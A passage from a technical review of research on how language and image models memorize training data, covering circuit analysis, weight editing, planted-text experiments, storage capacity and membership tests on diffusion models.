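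Their work also shows that counts of memorized passages are not always reproducible. When they retested passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized by the same models, 10–20% failed the exact-match test. The likely cause is small numerical differences between computers, which can change one token and make the whole passage fail.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) asked whether a model uses the same parts to begin reciting memorized text as to continue it. They looked for circuits, small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that are enough to reproduce a particular behavior. Finding a circuit requires pairs of inputs that make the model behave differently.

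They began with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the smallest GPT-Neo reproduces perfectly, and shortened each opening until the model no longer continued with the original text. From these shortened openings they built two sets of pairs:

- To study how recitation starts, they paired each opening with a similar passage that the model hadn't memorized. After the second passage, the model's first choice is the token that the memorized text needs. For example, after an opening that ends "South Korean fencer", the model prefers "who" although the original has a period. After a similar text about a sprinter, it chooses the period.
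- To study how recitation continues, they used the same opening twice, followed once by the original token and once by the model's own choice. "Polish weightlifter." leads to "He", as in the original, while "Polish weightlifter who" leads to "competed".

They then replaced activations from one member of a pair with those from the other and used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. If $b$ and $b'$ are the model's results on the two inputs, and $m$ is the result when the circuit carries the difference between them, the circuit's faithfulness is

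$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

Lasy and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that gave a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 connections, about 0.4% of those in the model, and the circuit for continuing one had only 14.

The starting circuit also controlled continuation. Replacing its activations in the second set of pairs reduced how often the model chose the memorized token from 97% to about 13%, the same as replacing all the model's activations. The continuing circuit did much worse on the first set, moving the model only 41% of the way from its own choice to the memorized token. A larger one with 141 connections moved it 73%. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the parts that start a recitation can also sustain it, but the parts that only sustain it can't reliably start it.

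This makes sense because a model has to recognize the passage to start reciting it, whereas a model that continues a recitation already has an extra token to guide it. But the asymmetry may also come from how the pairs were built. The inputs in the continuing pairs differ only in their last token, so their circuit only has to pass on information about that token. The inputs in the starting pairs differ throughout, so their circuit has to carry more information. Some of the continuations are also ordinary grammar, such as "He" after "Polish weightlifter," which a model can write without remembering a particular weightlifter.

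Both circuits also stopped memorized continuations in other kinds of text. On general web pages, either one reduced the share of correct memorized tokens from about 90% to 5%. Using them to restore a recitation worked much less well, raising the share from 5% to at most 24%. This is unsurprising, since restoring an exact recitation requires the right information, while almost any disturbance can end one.

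The circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired text. This means the circuits are better described as the connections that distinguish these pairs than as a complete mechanism for recitation. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger may give access to text stored more widely in the network. The pruning experiments on Stable Diffusion led to a similar view, but there researchers could show that the images remained in the model after pruning had removed the usual route to them.

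### Removing the directions that few inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided weights by how widely the model uses them, without first choosing passages to erase. They measured this by curvature, which is high along a direction in weight space if small movements along it raise the loss sharply.

For a memorized passage, the loss has high curvature along some directions in weight space, because a slight change to the weights along them stops the model from reciting the passage. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Directions with low average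 curvature are therefore a reasonable place to look for memorized text.

Calculating the full curvature of a large model would be impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and, for a weight matrix $W$, recorded the activations $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ at its output. The curvature is then approximately

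$$F \approx \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the first factor, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ those of the second. We can rewrite the weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j,$$

where the term for $i$ and $j$ has curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues kept the terms with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. This can remove much more than 40% of the terms. With eigenvalues of 10 and 1 on both sides, the four curvatures are 100, 10, 10 and 1. The first makes up 83% of the total, so the procedure would delete the other three terms.

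They edited two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. Given 64 tokens from memorized training passages, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases. The edited model did so in 3.4%. For famous quotations, which they hadn't used to choose the layers, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less:

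| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting training passages and quotations | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

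Frequency of use may explain the results in the table better than a scale from memory to reasoning. Among factual questions, accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. The edit seems to damage the parts of the model that few inputs rely on, including those used for memorized passages and obscure facts. Arithmetic might suffer because the model has memorized particular sums, but Merullo and colleagues point out that it might equally depend on precise calculation mechanisms that ordinary text rarely uses.

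A simpler edit, which removed the smallest components of the weight matrices without using any data, also suppressed recitation in the 7B model, so curvature wasn't essential. After this edit, the model still recited 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. How the directions respond to text is better evidence that curvature is related to memorization. In one late layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

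Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the passages. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model's average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. That is still far short of complete recitation, but it shows that the model could reproduce more of the passages than the original prompts elicited.

### Do simpler passages get memorized more easily?

Low dimension is associated with memorization in images, and Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, found a similar tendency in text. Arnold tested four GPT-Neo models on 150-token passages, grouped by how many exact copies of each passage appear in the Pile.

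The study treats the token vectors in each passage as a cloud of points and estimates the cloud's dimension from the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor to its distance to its nearest. In a cloud with $d$ dimensions, the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$. A website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, which corresponds to a median ratio of 1.40, and a description of travel around a lake had a dimension of 9.07, which corresponds to 1.08.

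Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, models of every size were more likely to memorize those with lower dimension. With 10 to 99 copies, this was still true of the larger models, but small models memorized high-dimensional passages slightly more often. With 100 or more copies, dimension made almost no difference.

However, this result is only loosely comparable to the one for images. Ross and colleagues' estimates came from the image model itself, whereas Arnold used vectors from BERT, a separate language model, to measure how varied the tokens are within a passage. Arnold's result therefore describes the text and doesn't directly show how GPT-Neo stores it. Similarly, simple images have low dimension whether or not a model has memorized them. Privacy policies are also full of stock phrases, so some low-dimensional passages may be easier to guess as well as easier to store.

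### Do the methods find the right weights?

Researchers normally can't check a claim about where a model stores a passage, because nobody knows the right answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created cases where they did know it. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of weights in the feed-forward layers and trained only those weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then scored each localization method by the share of neurons with changed weights that it identified.

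The second benchmark used passages that the models had memorized during ordinary training. Each method selected a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer, and the researchers then switched those neurons off. A good selection would remove the target passage while leaving other memorized passages intact.

Chang and colleagues compared five methods. One used the neurons' activations, another used gradients, and a third switched off neurons to find those that mattered most. They adapted the other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, from techniques for removing unnecessary parts of a network. The methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, with Hard Concrete first. This agreement is useful because the benchmarks have different weaknesses. In the first, the planted sentences have a known but artificial location, since ordinary training doesn't confine a passage to a few randomly chosen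 weights. The second uses naturally memorized text but can show only which neurons are needed to reproduce it.

In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected stopped the model from correctly predicting 57.7% of the target tokens on average. The method therefore found neurons that contribute to recall, but the model still predicted many of the tokens correctly when given the true text before each one, even though an exact-match test would classify nearly all such passages as no longer memorized.

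The methods had more trouble with specificity, as all five struggled to erase the target passage without damaging other memorized ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that the methods are promising but that precisely locating a single passage remains difficult. Researchers met the same difficulty with Stable Diffusion, where the selections for different images overlapped heavily.

More recent experiments have found much smaller sets of weights but have not solved this problem. Eichin and colleagues stopped the one-billion-weight Pythia from reciting any of the memorized passages in their sample by setting about 20,000 of its weights (0.002%) to zero. The loss on ordinary passages changed little. In models of up to a billion weights, changing a single attention head was enough. Since one intervention affected many unrelated passages, it probably disabled something they share, perhaps a step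 that recognizes the opening, as Stoehr and colleagues proposed for their rare-word head. However, Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same passages on which they tested the result, so the weights could instead store individual passages. Choosing the weights with half of the passages and testing on the other half would help to show which explanation is right, because disabling a shared mechanism should stop recitation in both halves, whereas removing weights that store individual passages should mainly affect the first half.

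## Planting known text in language models

Researchers can plant text in training data to find out what a language model would have written without a particular passage, which they can't learn from the finished model alone. They add their own passages to one model's training data, choose how often each appears, and train a second model the same way without them. Any systematic difference between the two models should then come from the planted text.

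### Two models that differ only in the planted text

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia on the Pile from saved checkpoints. They trained a control model on the original data and a treatment model on the same data in the same order, except that a planted passage replaced an example at regular intervals. They took 100 passages of 256 tokens from news, Wikipedia, code, research papers and novels published after the Pile's cutoff date, and checked that none shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They also made a version of each passage with its tokens in random order.

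The researchers measured memorization by prompting the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from all parts of a passage and recording the longest exact continuation. This can detect partial memorization that a test with one fixed opening would miss.

### How much repetition does it take?

Huang and colleagues planted a passage in a single training batch, tested the model over the next 200 steps, and found that it memorized very little. At its best, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced only about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. The learning rate was about twice the original and the batch was an eighth of the original size. Both changes favor memorization, so a model should memorize even less from a single exposure in real training.

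Huang and colleagues then looked at passages the same model had memorized during its original training. In their sample, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole training set. They inspected the remaining 6% by hand. About half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and the others were slight variants of more common text, patterns such as number sequences, or combinations of frequent phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the passage could already write it. They conclude that memorization from a single exposure is probably an illusion.

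The number of repetitions needed for memorization depends on the model, so Huang and colleagues don't give a fixed one. A model with 2.8 billion weights memorized longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. Later checkpoints also memorized more than earlier ones. Shuffled passages were usually harder to memorize than ordinary ones, although they contained the same rare words. Huang and colleagues credit Tirumala and colleagues (2022) with the idea that a model uses rare words only as a label for looking up the rest of a passage. If that were so, shuffling should have mattered less.

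The number of repetitions needed to detect memorization also depends on how researchers test for it. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights from scratch and planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the training data up to 256 times each. When a Wikipedia passage appeared 4 times in 100 billion tokens, the larger model's loss on it was measurably lower than on passages left out of training. Tests of exact recitation showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. On some tests, a single copy of a question raised the model's accuracy on it. The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens, so a passage's share of the training data matters more than the raw count.

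*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured these partial traces in bits. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Tan and colleagues trained one for three passes over records in which they had planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information.

| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored, on average | Rough chance of guessing the number |
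|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

After the number appears once in training, the adapter contains information about it, but an attacker would almost never extract the number. This helps reconcile the results of Huang and colleagues with the single-copy effects in Hubble, because a few exposures can change a model's predictions without making it reproduce the text.

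### Which parts of the opening matter

Huang and colleagues also tested how the opening of a memorized passage leads to the rest. While the treatment model was reciting, they took the activation of one token in the opening, at one layer, and replaced it with the activation from random text at the same position. If the next recited token changed, it depended on that activation. Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ after which the model still produces the memorized token. The token's dependence on the opening is then

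$$1-\min_l p_l.$$

(The paper prints a maximum, but its statement that the first recited token always scores 1 requires a minimum.)

The first recited token always depended on the opening, but many later ones did not. Those often followed from the grammar of the text already written, such as a closing parenthesis after an opening one. In passages with little structure, the recited tokens depended more on rare tokens in the opening. So a few tokens in the opening trigger parts of what follows, and Huang and colleagues think the model's ordinary language ability fills in the rest.

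The recitation depended mostly on activations in the middle layers, where the model has already combined information from several words, so the triggers are not simply particular words. The model with 6.9 billion weights sometimes still recited the text when the opening used a synonym or a different name of the same kind.

A token that doesn't depend on the opening may still come from memory. The researchers replaced one activation at a time, so they could miss a dependence that runs through two activations together. A recited token might also depend on the one before it only because the model learned that pair from the planted passage. The control model, which hadn't trained on the passages, gives a more direct estimate of memory's role. It correctly predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens, so general language ability accounts for roughly a quarter of them. To predict the rest, the treatment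 model needed something it had learned from the planted text.

### Moving activations into a model that never saw the passage

The control and treatment models come from the same checkpoint and have nearly the same weights, so activations from one still work in the other. Huang and colleagues gave both models the opening of a memorized passage and copied activations from the treatment model into the control model. If one internal state represented the whole passage, copying it should have let the control model reproduce the passage.

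Copying activations into the control model at some layers made it produce one or two memorized tokens, but it almost never produced four. When the researchers copied the last layer's activations, the model produced the next memorized token 85% of the time, which confirms that the transfer works. Copying the last layer can't affect the tokens after that, because later tokens can't attend to its output. They can attend to activations copied into earlier layers, but the model still almost never produced four memorized tokens.

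A recited passage therefore need not have a single internal representation. An autoencoder's decoder has to rebuild a whole image from one code, but a language model only has to determine the next token at each step, and the text it has already written helps it do so. The whole passage may never be present in the activations at once. This would also help explain why no one has found a sparse feature for a single memorized passage.

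The passage must still have changed the weights, and the transfers give some indication of where. For each layer, the researchers compared three conditions. They copied the layer's output from the treatment model, copied only its input and let the control model's own layer do the computation, or copied neither. If these lead to the memorized token with probabilities $p_{\text{out}}$, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$, the share of the layer's effect that the control model can reproduce is

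$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}.$$

With probabilities of 50%, 34% and 10%, for example, $R$ is 0.6. $R$ was above 0.5 for most attention and feed-forward layers, so layers that had never trained on the passage could largely replace those that had. It was only about 0.3 for a few of the lower layers, which probably store more of the passage. This fits the work of Stoehr and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues, which also emphasizes lower layers.

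Huang and colleagues take their results as evidence against the idea that particular weights are responsible for verbatim memorization. The transfers show only that recitation uses general machinery. They don't show that the stored information is spread throughout the model, because a small set of changed weights could hold it while the rest of the network turns it into text.

The researchers have stronger evidence that a model can still recite a passage after an attempt to remove it. They applied several removal methods to GPT-Neo, including the sparse fine-tuning of Stoehr and colleagues, and then tried about 1,000 altered versions of each prompt. Some versions started or ended at a different point in the passage, and others replaced words with similar ones. For the two methods based on fine-tuning, these prompts raised the share of passages the model recited in full, at 50 tokens each,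 from 22% to 56%. Some of this increase comes from the number of attempts, but no prompt could recover a long, distinctive passage that was no longer in the weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues likewise recovered images from Stable Diffusion after pruning intended to remove them.

### How much can the weights hold?

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training models on random strings. A model can predict a passage of ordinary training text well either because it has stored the passage or because it has learned English. The published version, *How much can language models memorize?*, calls the first unintended memorization and the second generalization. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any success in predicting them must come from storage.

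For $N$ strings of $S$ tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the total information is

$$H=N\,S\log_2V.$$

Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so each string contains 704. A model that gives a string $x$ probability $p(x)$ could encode it in $-\log_2p(x)$ bits, and the difference between 704 and this code length is the amount the model has stored. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code takes 64 bits and the model has stored 640. As researchers add strings, the total stored rises and then levels off, and the highest total is the model's capacity.

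Morris and colleagues estimate this capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with one billion weights would then hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. The Pile is more than 1,800 times as large.

The 450 megabytes is an upper limit on how much a model trained in this way would store about particular examples, because a model trained on random strings has nothing else to learn. An ordinary language model also uses its weights for grammar, facts and other patterns that help it predict new text. Morris and colleagues found that as a deduplicated training set grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell to the rate for unseen passages. The remaining successful extractions therefore reflected generalization.

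A model can use all its storage capacity and still be unable to recite any of its training text. Suppose a model spread its 3.6 billion bits evenly over 100 million random strings like those of Tan and colleagues. It would store 36 of the 704 bits in each string, which would raise the probability of a correct token from 1 in 2,048 to only about 1 in 1,400. But if the text were English, the model could recite more than 3.6 billion bits (450 megabytes) of it, because it would have to store only what it couldn't predict from the patterns of English it has learned.

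The figure of 3.6 bits per weight varies with the model and its training. Morris and colleagues measured 3.83 bits when they trained with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 in a very small model but only 3.04 after a shorter training run, so storage depends on how long training lasts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for a different transformer family that had to memorize random labels. All these figures measure what training achieved, so models might be able to store more. The only certain maximum is the size of the weights themselves, 2 gigabytes for a billion 16-bit numbers.

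In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained and tuned their models too little. They trained small transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, repeating each as many as 40,000 times. The width a one-layer model needed to learn every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their count of slowly growing weights leaves out the table of token vectors, which grew with the number of facts and could hold much of the information, so the result doesn't mean that each weight can hold an unlimited amount.

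Capacity measurements also offer a clue to where language models store text. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much random text as equally large adapters on attention layers in a small model, and more than four times as much in a larger one. But this shows only where training can easily put new information when researchers restrict it to one kind of layer.

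### Giving repeated text its own neurons

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) asked whether training could keep memorized text separate from general ability. They first tested how separate the two are after ordinary training. They trained one model on 20,000 simple children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each, and a second on the same data with a random string of tokens, called a canary, attached to each repeated story. They then used two localization methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated text.

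The gradient-based method removed the random strings very effectively but struggled with the natural stories. With both methods, removing natural stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing random strings did. This suggests that memorized natural text shares neurons with general language ability, and that memorized random strings depend less on that ability. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simple linear network, gradient descent favors a solution that shares neurons in this way over one that keeps memorization separate.

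Their first attempt at separation let repeated stories update only certain neurons and all other text update only the rest. This made the model worse at predicting new text, because most neurons could no longer learn anything general from the repeated stories. Switching off the neurons for repeated text made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had come to rely on them.

In the successful design, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are active for all text, and the remaining 30% form a pool of memorization sinks. Each training document has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the document appears. The shared neurons can therefore learn from repeated text, and the document's sinks are protected from most updates caused by other documents. After training, researchers switch off the whole pool.

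In the small experiment, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. A model with its sinks switched off had about 66% of the loss on those stories of a model that hadn't memorized them, and it predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off the sinks removed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

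Ghosal and colleagues propose that an ordinary model repeatedly learns and partly forgets text that recurs in training. When a passage appears, the loss on it falls. Updates from other text then overwrite some of what the model stored, and the model stores it again at the next appearance, possibly in different neurons. After many rounds, the passage has left traces in much of the network. Sinks interrupt this process because they retain the passage between appearances, so the shared neurons have less to learn each time it returns. When the researchers followed one passage that appeared every 40 steps, its loss rose and fell much less with sinks than without them.

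If this is right, researchers have had trouble locating text in finished models partly because of ordinary training, not just because of poor methods. But the sinks never captured everything, and showing that a design can gather text in one place is only indirect evidence of where text goes without it. Ghosal and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a determined attacker could recover the stories after the sinks are turned off.

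Ghosal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Eichin and colleagues, who stopped a Pythia model from reciting by zeroing 0.002% of its weights, but the two groups used different standards of success. A single wrong token ends an exact recitation, whereas Ghosal and colleagues wanted the loss on a story to rise to what it would be if the model had never memorized it. A model could easily get a token wrong without its loss rising that far.

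### How memorization builds up and fades

Eichin and colleagues split the learning and forgetting of a passage into separate causes. If $\ell_s(x)$ is the loss on passage $x$ after step $s$, and $B_s$ is the batch of training examples at that step, then

$$\ell_{s+1}(x)-\ell_s(x)=\sum_{z\in B_s}I_s^z(x)+I_s^{\text{momentum}}(x)+I_s^{\text{decay}}(x).$$

Each term is the effect of one training example, momentum from earlier updates, or weight decay. Negative terms mean learning and positive terms mean forgetting. Eichin and colleagues left out the momentum term because Pythia's published checkpoints don't include momentum. They calculated the other terms for their simulated updates, not for each passage's original appearances.

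In the Pythia model with one billion weights, memorization began within the first 1% of training. The loss on passages with more than five copies separated from the loss on ordinary text after 256 steps, and the loss on rarer memorized passages did so after 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize, nearly twice the share for the comparison passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar leveled off at about the same time, so memorization developed alongside general language ability.

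Exact recitation appears later than these gains in individual tokens because it requires every token to be right. But a simple classifier could predict from measurements at step 10,000 which passages the final model would memorize. It was right 84% of the time using the loss alone and 91% of the time when it also used the measures of learning and forgetting.

After about step 256, updates from other text began to undo the model's memorization of the heavily duplicated passages, especially in the lowest layers. Weight decay also weakened this memorization. Both effects were weaker in larger models, which may be one reason they memorize more.

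Wei and colleagues tested forgetting directly by planting text during only part of training. By the end of training, the model had forgotten text planted in the first quarter. It memorized text planted in the last quarter more than text whose copies were spread over the whole run. Eichin and colleagues found little forgetting of rare memorized passages, but they studied only passages that the final model could still recite. Their sample therefore excludes any passages that the model learned and then lost, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

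### How much is planted text like naturally memorized text?

Huang and colleagues' experiments differ from ordinary training mainly in length. The researchers continued training for the equivalent of only one or two thousand original steps, with smaller batches and much shorter stretches of text, and tested the models soon after the planted text last appeared. In ordinary training, a model may have to retain a memorized passage through months of updates. The Hubble models are closer to ordinary ones because Wei and colleagues planted the text during full training runs. Even the longest run used only 500 billion tokens, though, while commercial models train on many trillions.

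Random strings are useful for measuring a model's capacity but much less useful for locating memorized prose. They are harder for models to memorize than ordinary passages, but Ghosal and colleagues found them easier to remove without damaging the model in other ways. A localization method that works well on random strings planted as canaries may therefore fail on a news article. Dentan and colleagues think the difference is smaller, and suggest that the attention patterns for a random canary are much like those for a software license with hundreds of copies. However, they trained their classifiers on passages from the Pile, so they are extrapolating to planted strings.

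Planted passages may also affect one another. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning experiments, adding more canaries early in training could change how well the model memorized a particular canary, even when that canary's position and number of copies stayed the same. Wei and colleagues checked for such effects by training separate models, each with only one category of planted text, and the results matched those of the model trained with all the categories. They compared averages for whole categories, so they could have missed an effect on a single passage.

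Most planted text consists of exact copies, whereas popular text on the web also appears in quotations, summaries and slightly different versions. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of such variation by planting paraphrases of biographies instead of identical copies. With many repetitions, the larger model trained on paraphrases produced personal details from a name alone more often than the one trained on exact copies. Experiments with identical copies may therefore overstate how much a model's memory of a text depends on its exact wording.

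## Recovering examples from latent codes

Researchers can often take a vector from inside a model and rebuild the image or text that produced it, sometimes exactly. This shows that the vector contains the input, but not that the weights do, because the information may have entered the model only when someone ran the input through it. To show that a training example is stored in the weights, researchers would have to rebuild it without using a vector computed from it.

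Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can rebuild hospital X-rays that it probably never trained on. In *LCMem*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) use the version from Stable Diffusion 2 on chest X-rays and celebrity faces, and describe the decoded images as nearly identical to the originals, even though the code has only one number for every 48 in the picture. The decoder combines general information about edges and textures, stored in its weights, with the details particular to the patient, stored in the code.

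### Searching for an image's code in a GAN

For a GAN with generator $G$ and a target image $y$, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, searched for the code

$$z^*(y)=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-y\|_2^2.$$

They started from a random code and used gradients to improve it, typically for about 50 steps. To check the search itself, they ran it on images the GAN had generated, for which a perfect code must exist. The search found one for most models, but never for a GAN trained on pictures of bedrooms. They excluded models like this from the analysis.

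They then compared the median error on training images, $M_{\text{train}}$, with the median error on unseen ones:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{M_{\text{unseen}}-M_{\text{train}}}{M_{\text{unseen}}}.$$

The table compares a GAN with GLO, a simpler method that gives each training image a fixed random code and trains the generator to reproduce the image from that code.

| Generator | Training faces | Error on training faces | Error on unseen faces | Gap |
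|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2% |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97% |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 76% |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 18% |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 4% |

A low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence of memorization. The GLO model trained on 26,000 faces reconstructs unseen faces far more accurately than the GAN reconstructs its own training faces, but neither model has a statistically significant gap between its errors on training faces and unseen faces. The large gaps in the small GLO models are much better evidence, because the search had the same chance of success with both sets of faces.

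Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in ordinary GANs. However, they couldn't train a good GAN on a few hundred faces, and GLO's gap also vanished at 26,000, so the size of the training set may matter more than the type of model. A median can also miss rare cases, since it would barely move if a generator had memorized 26 of its 26,000 faces. Ross and colleagues later found exact copies of training images in the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10.

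In *Image2StyleGAN* (2019), Abdal, Qin and Wonka showed that finding a code that reproduces an image doesn't prove the model stored that image. They searched a StyleGAN trained only on human faces for codes that would reproduce pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Codes of the usual 512 numbers gave poor results. When they allowed a separate vector for each of 18 layers, or 9,216 numbers in all, the network reproduced even the cars reasonably well, though it can't have stored them. Kowalczuk and colleagues found the same problem in Stable Diffusion, where a long enough search for a text embedding reproduced all the everyday photographs they tried.

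### How a decoder stretches its latent space

Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, studied whether the autoencoder affects which training images a latent diffusion model memorizes. Their starting point is that equal steps in the latent space don't produce equal changes in the image. If $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian at a code $z$, a small step $dz$ changes the image by $J\,dz$, and the squared size of that change is

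$$\|J\,dz\|^2 = dz^\top G\,dz,\qquad G=J^\top J.$$

The matrix $G$ is the pullback metric. It measures steps between codes by how much they change the image.

Suppose a code has two numbers, and the decoder stretches changes in the first by 3 and changes in the second by 0.5. Then

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The distortion is $\sqrt{\det G}=\sqrt{2.25}=1.5$, so a small square of codes becomes a patch of images with 1.5 times the area. The influence of each latent dimension is its diagonal entry in $G$, which is 9 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

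Unlike distortion, influence depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees would make both influences 4.625 but leave the distortion at 1.5. Ranking dimensions by influence is therefore useful only if the decoder responds differently to the code's own axes than to other directions.

Real codes have too many dimensions for an exact calculation, so Rao and colleagues estimate the influences with eight random vectors per image and approximate the distortion from the 20 largest stretching factors. The approximation leaves out the directions that the decoder compresses, so it measures how sensitive the image is to the few changes in its code that affect it most.

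Their main membership test gives the denoiser a clean code, sets the noise level as if the code were noisy, and measures how much noise the denoiser predicts. At a low noise level, the theoretically optimal denoiser would return a training image unchanged, so it would predict almost no noise. A small prediction therefore suggests that the image was in the training set.

In the first experiment, they pooled the training and unseen images, divided them into four equal groups by distortion, and ran the test within each group. The AUC was generally higher in groups with higher distortion. The differences were large for CIFAR-10 and small for CelebA, where distortion hardly varies between images. For ImageNet, the order of the groups changed at the lowest noise levels.

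In the second, they discarded the 40% of latent dimensions with the least influence before adding up the predicted noise. They tried this with four membership tests on six image collections. AUC rose by about 1 to 4 points out of 100, and the true positive rate at 1% false positives rose by about 1 to 32 percentage points. These are the results for the main test:

| Images | AUC, all dimensions | AUC, influential 60% | True positives, all dimensions | True positives, influential 60% |
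|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.913 | 19.9% | 24.6% |
| CelebA | 0.847 | 0.882 | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.726 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Pokémon | 0.935 | 0.948 | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| COCO | 0.937 | 0.969 | 29.8% | 49.4% |
| Flickr | 0.700 | 0.736 | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Discarding a random 40% of the dimensions slightly lowered the AUC in all six cases, so which ones are discarded matters. On a subset of ImageNet, the most influential tenth of the dimensions gave an AUC of 0.660 on its own, while the least influential tenth gave 0.547, not much better than guessing.

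The 32-point gain comes from the Pokémon pictures, where only 417 images were unseen and the threshold depended on about four of them. The COCO test had 2,500 unseen images and still gained 20 points, so the improvement isn't just a small-sample effect. But the last three rows are for versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that Rao and colleagues fine-tuned on 416 to 10,000 images, passing over each set at least 20 times. They don't show how well the test would work on the model's original two billion training images.

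It is also unclear why distortion matters. Rao and colleagues suggest that influential dimensions give the denoiser a stronger training signal, but they point out that the decoder isn't directly involved in training the denoiser. Image detail may explain some of the effect. Distortion correlated with the amount of fine detail at 0.72 for CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for ImageNet, and a plain image may be easy to denoise whether or not the model was trained on it. Detail can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for CelebA was −0.29. Comparing images with similar detail but different distortion would help separate the effects of detail and distortion.

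In these experiments, the researcher already has the picture and only tests whether the model trained on it. The experiments don't rebuild any images, despite the word "inversion" in the title.

### Rebuilding text from its embedding

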